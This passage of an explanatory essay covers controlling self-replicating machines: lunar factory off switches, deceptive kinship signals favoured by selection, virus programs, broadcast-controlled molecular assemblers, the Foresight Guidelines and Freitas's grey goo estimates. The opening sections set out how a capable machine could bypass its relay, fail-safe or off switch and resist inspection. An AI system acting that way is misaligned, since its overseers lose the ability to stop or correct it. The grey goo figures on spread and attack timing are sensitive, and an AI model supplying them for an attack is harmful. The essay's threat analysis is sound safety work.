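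Automatic repair could have the same effect. Von Tiesenhausen's basic layer constantly compares the state of the factory with a stored model of normal operation and corrects any departure from it. It also manages backup power. A sudden loss of main power is a departure from normal, so unless the designers programmed it to accept a shutdown on command, the layer might switch to the backup, just as a thermostat turns on the heat when an open window cools a room.

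The table shows the difference that would appear if a technician then went to the factory and cut the main power cable by hand.

| Why the signal fails | Capabilities needed | After someone cuts the cable |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver is broken | None | The factory stops |
| The factory never had a receiver | None | The factory stops |
| Backup power comes on automatically | None | The backup comes on again, until someone disconnects it |
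| A battery-powered robot replaces the open relay as a faulty part | Fixed routines for inspection and repair | The robot mends the cable if it has a routine for that |
| The factory has worked out what the relay does and bypassed it | All four | The factory may find another way to keep running |

A simple machine with a broken receiver is as hard to stop by radio as a clever one, but much easier to stop by other means, because it will not guard its cable or learn from the first attempt to stop it. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can reach the machine. A technician with a pair of cutters may be enough on Earth, but the Moon requires sending a technician or a robot, and the project was meant to avoid such trips.

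The lunar factories would multiply slowly. If a stop signal missed one factory in a thousand, those still running would need about 20 years to restore the old number, which is long enough to organise an expedition.

A fail-safe rule like the one in the robot-fighting contest, which stops a machine when it loses its signal, would deal with the simple failures. But it would also shut down healthy factories whenever the link failed, and anyone able to jam the channel could halt production. A clever machine could bypass the fail-safe circuit just as it bypassed the relay.

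The team also required the factories to resist "corrupting signals and commands", both from other machines and from outside, and it worried that an unfriendly power might inject false ones. This requirement conflicts with the off switch, because a stop command is also an outside signal that interferes with the factory's work. The factory has to accept the command from the right people and reject it from everyone else. If those people lose their key, the protection against sabotage blocks their stop command too, just as a broken receiver would.

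### Selection among machines

The team also saw that control might fail without any machine planning it. If a change in one machine's program makes it reproduce instead of doing its other tasks, its descendants will do the same and may come to dominate the population.

Suppose that 1,000 lunar factories use half their capacity to make goods and half to copy themselves, so their number doubles every four years. Another factory is altered to use all its capacity for copying, so its line doubles every two years. After 20 years, the altered factories make up about 3% of the total. After 40 years, they outnumber the others by 1,048,576 to 1,024,000. This can happen without anyone giving them a goal of taking over, and they need not be more intelligent than the rest.

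The team extended the argument with ideas from evolutionary biology. Machines that repair and supply others like themselves, and dismantle those that are different, should leave more descendants than machines that treat all alike. Once such machines spread, a machine that lets others inspect its structure risks being dismantled, because they might find that it is different. Machines would come to rely on signals of kinship instead. A machine that faked the signal could then obtain repairs, materials and energy it was not entitled to, and use them to make more machines that did the same. Machines that could detect the deception would then spread.

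If this happened, it would also weaken human control. An inspector has to look inside a machine to check whether it still has its off switch, and selection would favour machines that were hard to inspect. A machine that had learned to recognise friends by their signals might also accept commands from anyone who could imitate those signals.

The argument is stronger for machines neglecting other work than for machines sending false signals of kinship. Selection requires inherited differences in how fast machines reproduce, and a fault that shuts down the production of goods might be enough to create one. False signals require a much more elaborate change, and most random changes to a program only damage it. Such signals seem more likely to appear in machines that can rewrite their own programs than in machines that only make copying errors.

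Selection also takes time, and a plan that stops at 40 factories after three generations leaves little time for it. One of the team's options for passing on programs is for each machine to give its offspring exactly the program it received, regardless of what it has since learned or changed. Combined with a check for copying errors, this would remove most of the variation that selection works on. But it would also rule out the adaptable factories the team expected to need, whose programs would grow from one generation to the next.

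The team had no populations of machines to observe, so it reasoned from theories about animals. In later experiments, self-replicating computer programs and bacteria evolved ways around limits on their growth.

### Virus programs

A machine's instructions can also change because someone else replaces them. The team explained the danger by comparison with a biological virus, which cannot reproduce by itself. The virus puts its genetic material into a cell, which follows the new instructions as readily as its own and makes virus particles until it bursts. The team noted that machines may likewise carry out instructions "without knowing what they are being called upon to do".

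*Issues And Concepts For Further Consideration*, appendix 5K of the study, lists ideas that the team had no time to explore. One entry concerns competing factory machines that sabotage each other with software. A "hidden defect program" makes a machine produce faulty goods so that its owners retire it early. "Senility software" speeds up a rival's deterioration so that other machines can take it apart for its materials. A "Frankenstein program" sends an infected machine back to harm its makers. A "virus program" makes the host machine produce only what the invader directs.

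The virus program is the most serious of these for a self-replicating factory, because the factory can build so many things. Computer worms already make other people's machines copy them, but the result is only more software. An infected lunar factory could use its mines, furnaces and assembly robots to make a different machine. If the virus also copied itself into each new machine, those machines would continue the work elsewhere.

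The four capabilities are irrelevant here too. The host does not have to form a concept of its off switch or find it, because that work falls to whoever wrote the virus program. If the writer knew about the power relay, the program can include an instruction to bypass it, and a factory that can repair its own wiring has the tools to carry that out. Controllers on Earth can still use the relay to stop the infected factory if the writer overlooked it.

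## Molecular assemblers that receive instructions by broadcast

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, about the size of a bacterium or smaller, that would build objects by placing molecules with a tiny arm. Nobody has built one. In 1986, Drexler originally proposed an assembler that could build others like itself and kept a complete set of plans in its own memory, as von Neumann's constructor and the lunar factory do. A technician could not disable a machine that small with a pair of cutters.

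In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler suggested removing the plans from the assemblers and having one external computer broadcast simple commands to all of them at once. Ralph Merkle developed the idea that same year and called the simplified machines "gutless wonders". As Freitas and Merkle recount, each would barely be able to interpret an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left" (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter).

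In von Neumann's terms, the constructor stays in the machine and the description moves to the outside computer, so the machines can replicate without ever storing the description. No copier is needed, because the same description is used for every generation.

### From pressure pulse to moving arm

The assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 100 moving parts and floats in a liquid that carries commands as changes in pressure. Freitas and Merkle describe its 20 classes of piston, each responding at a different pressure. In one version, the first class moves at 10 atmospheres, the next at 20 and so on. A moving piston drives a ratchet, which lengthens or shortens one of the struts that position the assembler's arm. The operator steers the arm by raising and lowering the pressure in the right order.

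The scheme is a little clumsy because raising the pressure from 20 atmospheres to 50 also moves the pistons with thresholds at 30 and 40, and the commands have to allow for this. Drexler estimated that the arm could perform about 200 operations a second, enough to build something as complex as the assembler in about a day. He did not explain how the finished copy would leave its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

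Freitas and Merkle later worked out a design of their own in more detail. Its commands take this route:

1. A generator beside a tiny chamber of liquid sends out ten million pressure pulses a second.
2. Each pulse pushes in a piston in the assembler's wall, and a spring pushes it back. The piston moves 5 nanometres for each atmosphere of pressure above the first.
3. The piston drives a chain of mechanical parts, which responds differently to pulses of 1 to 2 atmospheres and pulses of 2 to 3.
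4. The chain moves two arms, which take carbon from acetylene dissolved in the liquid and add it to the object under construction.
5. If the object is a new assembler, it stays locked until the operator raises the pressure to 4 atmospheres.

Molecules in the liquid constantly jostle the piston, so a weak pulse could be indistinguishable from this random motion. Freitas and Merkle make the pulses strong enough to keep the error rate to one in 10^15 pulses, which gives a sequence of 10^13 pulses a 99% chance of running without an error. At ten million pulses a second, that sequence takes over 11 days.

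These figures come from calculation. Freitas and Merkle acknowledged in 2004 that no one had yet demonstrated a piston of this size driven by sound. They cited evidence from larger devices, such as flaps 45 thousandths of a millimetre across that ultrasound had lifted upright. Those flaps are hundreds of times wider than the piston.

### When the signal stops

In Freitas and Merkle's design, the pulses supply both power and commands, so if the generator stops, the arms stop and leave the copy unfinished. Merkle's first design, from 1992, took its power from fuel in the liquid, so if the broadcast had stopped, the assembler would still have had power but no instructions.

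This reverses the problem of the lunar factory's broken receiver, because an assembler whose piston jams stops working. Machines that miss the signal stop multiplying, so nobody has to get a stop command to every machine. The doubling time also doesn't matter much, since the operator can end the copying at any moment by switching off one generator.

The drawback is that the operator can't control one machine separately. Every assembler in the liquid receives the same pulses and makes the same movements, so a command that stops one stops them all. In Merkle's first design, each assembler followed only the instructions meant for it, but it needed an onboard computer to pick them out.

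### The case for calling it safe

Freitas and Merkle claim three advantages for broadcast control. The part that copies itself becomes smaller and simpler, because it needs no memory for the plans and almost no equipment to interpret them. The operator can also redirect the machines quickly. After 20 rounds of copying, one arm has become about a million, and changing the broadcast switches all of them to making something else. Finally, they call the arrangement "inherently safe", because the constructors cannot function by themselves.

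Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving a mutation or evolving, and if it does not compete with living things for resources. They argue that their assembler meets the last condition because it gets its carbon from acetylene rather than from the complex molecules in organisms.

Freitas and Merkle say broadcast control is safe because the replicator can be separated from something vital. They apply this reasoning whether the vital thing is information or a vitamin part, and whether or not the replicator is biological. On their account, a broadcast assembler is safe for the same reason as the gut bacterium that dies without thymidine.

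Needing broadcast instructions is not quite equivalent to needing a supplied chemical or part. An organism or machine may find a missing chemical in its surroundings, but it won't find trillions of pressure pulses in the right order. However, information is much easier to copy than a vitamin part, and mule factories that lacked only software had the same weakness.

A designer can use both safeguards together. Freitas and Merkle describe a design from 2000 by the company Zyvex, in which a robotic arm a fraction of a millimetre across builds a second arm on a facing surface. The two then build two more, and the number keeps doubling until arms cover both surfaces. People make the parts beforehand and place them exactly where the arms will reach for them. An outside computer sends the commands, and power also comes from outside. Each arm has only two joints and a gripper, so the surfaces have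 to move to provide the other three directions of motion. Someone who stole an arm would have no parts, power or commands for it, and the arm could not reach most of what it needed.

### What it costs in speed

An arm without a computer needs somebody to spell out every step. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, estimated what this does to the time a machine takes to copy itself. The simple machine in his comparison is a single arm with a receiver, made of 10 million atoms. The arm takes about 10,000 steps to place each atom, and each step requires a command. At a million commands a second, a copy takes:

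10^7 atoms × 10^4 steps ÷ 10^6 steps per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

His complex machine is a miniature factory with about 100 specialised production lines. It has 2 × 10^12 atoms, 200,000 times as many, but it places 10^15 atoms a second and so could copy itself in 2 milliseconds. Hall then calculated how long each machine would take to multiply until its population could place 10^20 atoms a second, enough to make products of visible size.

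| | Single arm run by broadcast | Complex factory |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy itself | 28 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| Doublings needed | 60 | 17 |
| Time to reach visible output | 69 days | 34 milliseconds |

Hall deliberately chose extremes, and most of the gap comes from specialisation, since a hundred production lines outperform one arm whatever the control method. But broadcasting accounts for some of it. He notes that an arm with its own internal controllers would be faster, though more complicated. A machine that could carry out "move to this position" by itself would need one command where the simple arm needs thousands.

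The faster machine is also worth having for its own sake. Hall calculated that the quickest way to get one is to let the simple arms double 17 times, which takes 472 hours and produces 131,072 of them, and then have them all build the complex factory in another 42 hours. In the system he proposes, the early robots have no onboard control and obey signals sent through a framework they are attached to. Later robots have their own computers, and the framework eventually becomes a network that coordinates them. Hall's system therefore stops using broadcast control as its machines become more capable. A designer who kept it for safety would have slower machines than a competitor who did not.

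### Who holds the transmitter

Under broadcast control, safety depends on the person or AI that sends the commands rather than on the machines. Constructors that follow any pulse of the right strength will also follow pulses sent by a thief. A mistake in the broadcast reaches every machine at once. Freitas and Merkle prefer a single source of control to several. A single source is easier to guard, but nobody can overrule it.

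Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, suggested encrypting the broadcast. Encryption would keep outsiders from composing their own commands, but each constructor would need equipment to decrypt the signal and store a key. That equipment would bring back some of the complexity that Drexler and Merkle had removed.

An operator could also broadcast commands to build an assembler that acts on stored instructions, with a memory, a computer and a full set of plans, if the constructors' arms and materials were adequate. The operator would then have no control over the new assembler, despite still controlling the constructors that built it.

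### Machines that remember their commands

Whether a machine stores its instructions is partly a matter of degree. In Merkle's first design, the computer repeated the broadcast periodically, and each assembler stored enough of it to keep working until the next repetition. An assembler that stores one minute of commands keeps working for a minute after the broadcast ends. If it stores all the commands it needs to make a copy, and can return to the first one, it no longer needs the broadcast. For its offspring to work without the broadcast too, it must also copy the stored commands into them. It is then a von Neumann machine, with a copier and a description.

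This is unlikely to happen by accident to a gutless wonder, which would have to acquire a memory, a way to replay it and a copier all at once. If it ran on pressure pulses, it would also need a new source of power. But the instructions could be recorded outside the machine. At one bit per pulse, a sequence of 10^13 pulses takes up 1.25 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Someone with that disk, a stolen assembler, a pulse generator and a supply of acetylene would have everything needed to make more assemblers.

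Freitas and Merkle also list an intermediate arrangement, in which the machine carries its plans on board but they stay encrypted or locked until an outside signal opens them. This would need far less broadcasting. But once the plans are open, ending the broadcast no longer stops the machine, and the operator has to send a second signal to lock them again. If the receiver breaks before then, the operator faces the same problem as with the runaway lunar factory.

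Even a constructor with no memory might pass on faults to the machines it builds. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a badly made robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint had not changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point to them, comparing such a fault to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. This possibility weakens the claim that broadcast machines can't evolve, though they would still stop when the signal did.

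### The Foresight Guidelines

None of this stops someone from building assemblers that carry their own instructions. Freitas and Merkle want national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe. In February 1999, a group that included Drexler and Merkle met in Monterey, California, to draft voluntary rules. These became the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, published for open review in 2000.

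Under these rules, developers should not make any replicator that is able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters recommended several ways to ensure this:

- The machine depends on an artificial fuel or vitamin that does not occur in nature.
- It needs a broadcast in order to replicate, and in some cases to work at all.
- Its control signals run through the whole device, so that no part works separately.
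- It has a termination date, after which it stops.

Developers should also have their replicating systems generate audit trails, which would help investigators trace a stray machine to its source but would not stop it. A termination date would stop the machine, as long as its clock worked and its offspring inherited the date unchanged.

The drafters also planned for developers who might not choose broadcast control. They added a rule that developers of machines that carry their own plans should encrypt the plans so that any copying error scrambles them.

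### One wrong bit

Suppose a machine's plan consists of eight bits. The first seven describe its working parts, and the last is 1 if the machine has an off switch and 0 if it doesn't. The plan is 10110101. If the machine stores it in plain form, an error in the last bit gives 10110100. That is a valid plan for a machine without an off switch, and that machine's descendants will lack one too.

Now suppose the machine stores the plan in code. The key is a secret list that pairs each of the 256 possible plans with an eight-bit code, in random order. The machine copies the code unchanged and decodes it only to build.

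| Event | Code in memory | Plan after decoding | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 01101110 | 10110101 | Works and has an off switch |
| A copying error changes the last bit | 01101111 | 11010011 | Does not work, because four bits of the plan are wrong |
| Somebody with the key deletes the switch | 11000010 | 10110100 | Works and has no off switch |

The error changes one bit of the code, and the list pairs the new code with an unrelated plan. With only eight bits, that plan might happen to describe a working machine. But almost no random combination of many millions of bits describes one, so for a plan that long the chance is negligible.

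Scrambling has an advantage over a checksum, a number computed from the plan that the machine can use to detect a change. A checksum protects the machine only if some device compares the numbers and halts construction when they differ, and von Neumann had asked who checks the checker. A scrambled plan needs no such device, because the parent cannot build a working machine from it.

The cipher has to treat the entire plan as one unit, and many common ones don't. Some encrypt each bit separately, so one wrong bit in the encrypted plan causes only one wrong bit in the decoded plan. Others work on short blocks, which could be worse than no encryption, because an error in the block that described the off switch would wreck the switch and leave the rest of the machine intact. The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is clearer on this point than the original, since it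 calls for an encoding in which any error destroys the decoded information.

As the last row of the table shows, the rule cannot stop a person with the key from decoding the plan, removing the switch and encoding the result. Every later copy will then decode perfectly. The rule also cannot catch a mistake that a designer makes before encrypting the plan.

Keeping the key secret is also difficult, because every machine needs a key to read its own plan. If the cipher uses the same key for encoding and decoding, anyone who takes a machine apart may be able to extract the key and write new plans. Public-key ciphers use separate keys, so the developers could keep the encoding key to themselves. An intruder would then have to rebuild the decoder as well as change the plan, which is harder but still possible for someone with an assembler.

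### How far the rules reach

Zyvex, where both Freitas and Merkle worked, was the first company to support the guidelines. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but pointed out that people could relax them later. In 2003 the guidelines influenced a bill in the US House of Representatives that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

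The drafters knew that voluntary rules would restrain only people who chose to follow them. They also doubted compulsory rules, arguing that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein, who revised the guidelines for several years, conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He thought that defence might require an "immune system" of machines that find and disable hostile replicators, but warned that an attacker could turn such a system against itself.

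Lewis (2009) reports another proposal, an international treaty that would let countries develop autonomous replicators safely, partly because a defence might need them. If a defence did need them, some of the people most concerned about safety would have a reason to build the machines that the guidelines discourage. Estimates of how much damage a free replicator could do differ widely.

### Factories instead of free assemblers

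By 2004 Drexler had concluded that manufacturers did not need self-replicating assemblers. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had written with Phoenix. They argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already argued for a relatively large, self-contained factory under central control.

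In such a factory, tiny machines would stay fixed in place like the equipment on an assembly line. Some would make very small blocks, others would join these into larger ones, and so on up to the finished product. Each machine would do one job and depend on its neighbours for everything else. The Foresight Institute adopted the idea in its 2004 guidelines, which compare a machine removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The institute now told designers of molecular manufacturing systems not to use self-replicating machines, but it kept rules for any that somebody might build.

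Fixed machines are both safer and more efficient than free assemblers. A fixed machine can specialise because it doesn't have to contain everything needed to make another one, as a free assembler does. Hall's figures support this, since his production lines were much faster than the arm in his design. Even a manufacturer who doesn't care about safety therefore has a reason to avoid free assemblers, which broadcast control could not provide.

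The factory as a whole may still be able to copy itself. In Hall's mature system, no single machine reproduces, but assembly lines build robots and the robots build more assembly lines. The 2004 guidelines define a self-replicating machine as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to make another. By that definition, neither a broadcast assembler nor a factory that gets its instructions from outside is self-replicating, even if it can copy itself.

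A contributor to the Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* compares two machines to show how easily replication can return. One makes tiny blocks from acetylene, and the other, which is simpler, only assembles ready-made blocks. The block-maker would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery before it could build itself. The simpler machine could probably be made entirely of blocks, and it could then build a copy of itself from the cassettes of blocks its owner buys. Those cassettes are vitamin parts, so whoever sells them could limit the number of machines, at least until somebody used a block-maker to fill cassettes at home.

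Jacobstein considers the main risk of these factories to be their products, which could include large quantities of cheap, powerful weapons. A factory that can make almost any mechanical device might also make an independent assembler that carries its own plans, if somebody supplied the design. Cutting the factory's power would stop it from making more assemblers but would not affect one that had already left.

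## Estimates of the grey goo risk

Grey goo, in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the living environment, is the worst outcome anyone has proposed for an escaped assembler. Drexler described it in 1986, in a book he later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). He imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, and tough artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything. The bacteria could spread like pollen, multiply quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a single speck of such machines would be enough to destroy all life.

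The grey goo scenario assumes a machine that escapes nearly every means of control. It carries its own instructions, so cutting off broadcast instructions would not stop it, and it has no working off switch. It makes all its parts from the material it consumes, so nobody can withhold a part it is unable to make. It gets its energy from living things and sunlight, which people could not cut off without destroying the life they want to save.

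A machine like that would be hard to build. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, which lists five capabilities the machine would have to fit into one tiny package. It must move around, keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, hold a full set of plans with a computer to read them, break down whatever it lands on into simple ingredients, and build copies from those ingredients. The machinery in a molecular factory needs only the last of these.

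In the same chapter, Drexler suggested ways to prevent an accident. Besides artificial vitamins and counters that end copying, he proposed keeping replicators behind several walls or in orbit, and giving each one several copies of its instructions to compare. He expected all this to be fairly easy for whoever built assemblers first. He considered theft and abuse a greater problem because they would involve intelligent opponents.

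### How fast it could happen

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify the scenario. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the environment. He began with the simplest machine he thought could do it, which has two of Drexler's proposed arms, a small computer and about 70 million atoms in total. Each arm would perform about a million operations a second, so he put the copying time at 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

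All living things on Earth weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and 23% of that is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of diamond-like machines. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms, so a population starting from one machine would have to double 109 times to reach that mass. At 100 seconds each, the doublings would take three hours. Freitas calculated just over two hours because he assumed that every part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished.

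He expected the process to be slower than this because the machines also have to spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the globe from one place. Released at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would need six hours, and at a million sites, 40 minutes. An accident would presumably start in one place, so the shorter times apply only to an attack.

A shortage of sulphur could also slow self-replicating machines. Living things contain little of it, and the published designs for diamond-like machinery use enough to make copying take up to 41 times as long, though other designs might need less.

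### The heat limit

Waste heat turned out to be a tighter limit. Building anything molecule by molecule gives off heat, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling must take if the planet is to stay below a chosen temperature:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat the machines release during that doubling. R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 × 10^6 metres. T is the permitted temperature in kelvin, ε (0.97) measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.75 × 10^17 watts. The denominator is the heat the Earth can radiate at temperature T minus the heat it receives from the Sun.

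In this simplified model the Earth without replicators is at 281 K, or 8°C. Suppose that the machines warm it by only 4 degrees, which Freitas took to be about the least that climate scientists would notice at once:

- The Earth radiates 1.85 × 10^17 watts at 285 K.
- Subtracting sunlight leaves 10^16 watts for the replicators.
- Freitas assumed 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. For 5 × 10^15 kilograms, that makes 5 × 10^23 joules.
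- 5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

Freitas rounded this to 20 months, which became the best-known figure in the paper. It depends almost entirely on the 100 megajoules. His results for other values, converted from seconds, show how much:

| Temperature of the Earth | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees warmer | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
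| 19 degrees warmer | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| Boiling point of water | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Drexler estimated the 100 megajoules for processes that make no special effort to save energy, and thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came close to the lower figure, and argued that early machines would be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that anyone designing a machine to escape notice would try to make it efficient. He added that plants already use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so Freitas was assuming that advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than plants.

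The calculation's heat figure of 5 × 10^23 joules also looks too high. Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules. Apart from sunlight, which the formula already counts, the machines can give off only as much heat as they get from their food. Using 10^23 joules shortens the last doubling from 19 months to about four.

However, the earlier doublings also take time. Once the machines reach the heat limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so by Freitas's rule the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as the final doubling. With the lower figure for heat, this period lasts about eight months in the version that warms the Earth by 4 degrees.

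### Speed against detection

Freitas concluded that fast replicators would give off enough heat for satellites to detect, while replicators slow enough to stay cool would give people more time to find them by taking samples. Very slow ones may make no progress at all, because plants would grow back if the machines removed less than a certain share of the world's living matter each year, estimated at between 0.4% and 10%.

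In one of his examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until the Earth is 19 degrees warmer. They reach this heat limit when they weigh a total of 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of the living matter on Earth. The remaining 17 doublings take another seven months. Finney estimated that a machine that released 10 megajoules per kilogram would shorten this to about three weeks.

Finney also called the 20-month scenario absurd, because it would take that long only if the machines were meant to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed. People would notice the destruction of a city well before they noticed a rise in temperature. That supports Freitas's view that detection is easy, but leaves open whether anyone could do much about the machines in the time remaining.

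Detection helps least against what Freitas calls grey dust, machines that float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. He calculated that they could blot out the Sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them when they blocked 1% of it, only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Monitors that count dust particles might detect them far earlier, if someone developed monitors that could distinguish the machines from ordinary dust.

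Freitas proposed a defensive net around the whole Earth, with fibres a nanometre thick. Tiny robots that cannot copy themselves would carry it, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million places. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, much longer than the three and a half hours of warning. Freitas thought the defenders could still catch up, because the self-replicating machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another from the Sun.

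In his view, the highest near-term risk might come from a much simpler machine that eats only one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was asphalt and tyre rubber, because vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. Such a machine would not need to digest everything, which is probably the hardest of the five capabilities to build.

### From accident to deliberate use

Freitas thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because somebody would have to work towards it for a long time or try to evolve general-purpose artificial life in hardware. He therefore recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves, while allowing software simulations to continue.

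The 2004 proposal for factories with fixed machinery further weakened the argument that grey goo could arise by accident, because manufacturers no longer had a reason to build free replicators. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as saying that molecular manufacturing posed no risk of accidental grey goo at any point. The Center was more worried about blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists, because people already release computer viruses and worms just because they can.

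Drexler later called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He and Phoenix argued that weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build and more attractive to funders, so they expected the main danger to come from military competition. A machine that kills indiscriminately is of little use to someone who wants to destroy a particular enemy.

In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, Drexler blames a misreading of his book for much of what followed. He had described replicating assemblers that would use specially prepared materials and be harmless if sensibly designed. Films, games and fiction turned them into bug-like "nanobots" that were bound to run amok. According to Drexler, researchers who worked on coatings and small particles did not want the public to associate them with nanobots, so they dismissed molecular manufacturing as a whole. He says the organisers of the US government's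 nanotechnology programme gave the subject no speaker and no funding.

Drexler's complaint is fair about the phrase "bound to", since the 1986 chapter devotes many pages to prevention. But the chapter also warns that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents", and readers understandably remembered the dust. Drexler accepted part of the responsibility. He said he would still have described the dangers, but under a duller name such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have introduced the desktop factory sooner, as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

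The grant-maker Open Philanthropy came to a similar view when it investigated atomically precise manufacturing, roughly another name for molecular manufacturing. It thought grey goo would require deliberate design, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could build it or would want to. It was more concerned that small groups could make weapons cheaply and in large numbers, and gave new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium as examples. The investigation was brief and consisted mainly of conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, so its support for Drexler's view is not entirely independent.

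In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler suggested building factories that can make only a narrow range of products. He argued that converting one to make weapons would be very difficult without tools as dangerous as an unrestricted factory. But he knew of no effective policy to stop a country from developing an unrestricted factory on its own.

### Whether anyone could build it

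Freitas's 70-million-atom machine and its 100-second copying time are based on Drexler's calculations, which other scientists have disputed. The best-known critic, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so an assembler would need a separate "magic finger" to control each of them. He said that there is not enough room for so many fingers and that the atoms would stick to them.

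Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would guide reactive molecules into position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds. The dispute culminated in an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry without fingers. But he argued that enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. In a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler answered that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water.

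Drexler's argument was stronger than Smalley's, since chemists make many things without water. But refuting Smalley's objection does not show that an assembler would work.

The physicist Richard Jones raised more specific difficulties with Drexler's approach, which Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes as essentially mechanical and reliant on hard materials such as diamond. Jones doubted that very small pieces of diamond would keep their designed shapes, because surface atoms tend to rearrange themselves. He also expected heat to shake the parts, and friction between them to waste more energy than Drexler had calculated.

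Drexler's route to hard machines starts with soft ones made of proteins and DNA, which would build slightly harder ones, and so on. Open Philanthropy found that Jones was sceptical about that step as well. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials. Drexler had proposed only a limited range, so it is unclear how much he and Moriarty disagreed.

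The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006. It identified no specific errors, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments. Drexler welcomed this as the first competent review in 20 years. But it is a weak endorsement, and Freitas's estimates depend on speed and efficiency. Bacteria are proof that machines of this size can copy themselves, but it is still unknown whether rigid ones could do so ten times as fast, on almost any food.

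The technology has not developed as Drexler expected. *The slow road to digital matter*, on Jones's blog Soft Machines, recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025, which did not happen. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook by an admirer of Drexler's book, includes a July 2026 assessment that molecular technology keeps improving but is wet and chemical, and that future versions will probably look more like biology than clockwork.

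Some people remain optimistic about nanotechnology. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, Clark (2026) told a mailing list in May that a new paper had overcome the problem of sticky fingers. He explained that scanning microscopes could already place single atoms but could not fully control how they bonded. Even complete control of bonding would supply only one of the five capabilities that grey goo needs. No one has built a molecular assembler, let alone one that feeds itself.

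### Defences and their dangers

In 1986, Drexler proposed the "immune system" of machines that Jacobstein later thought might be necessary, calling it "active shields". He acknowledged that a replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so there would be a dangerous period between the two. He hoped that the group that developed assemblers first would use automated engineering to get through this period quickly. If machines designed a million times faster than people, a year's lead would equal a million years of human work. He also made the demanding assumption that this group would use its military advantage to keep rivals from catching up.

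Freitas made the case for having the defence ready in advance. Defenders can stockpile machines before an attack, and these machines have only to fight, while the replicators must also copy themselves. Disabling a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. He also gave a condition for holding a population of replicators steady:

mass of defenders ≥ mass of replicators × (time to find and disable one ÷ copying time)

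The defence depends mainly on how quickly the defenders can find the replicators. If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender needs 10 seconds to deal with each one, the defenders can weigh a tenth as much as the replicators. If finding each one takes an hour, the defenders must weigh 36 times as much.

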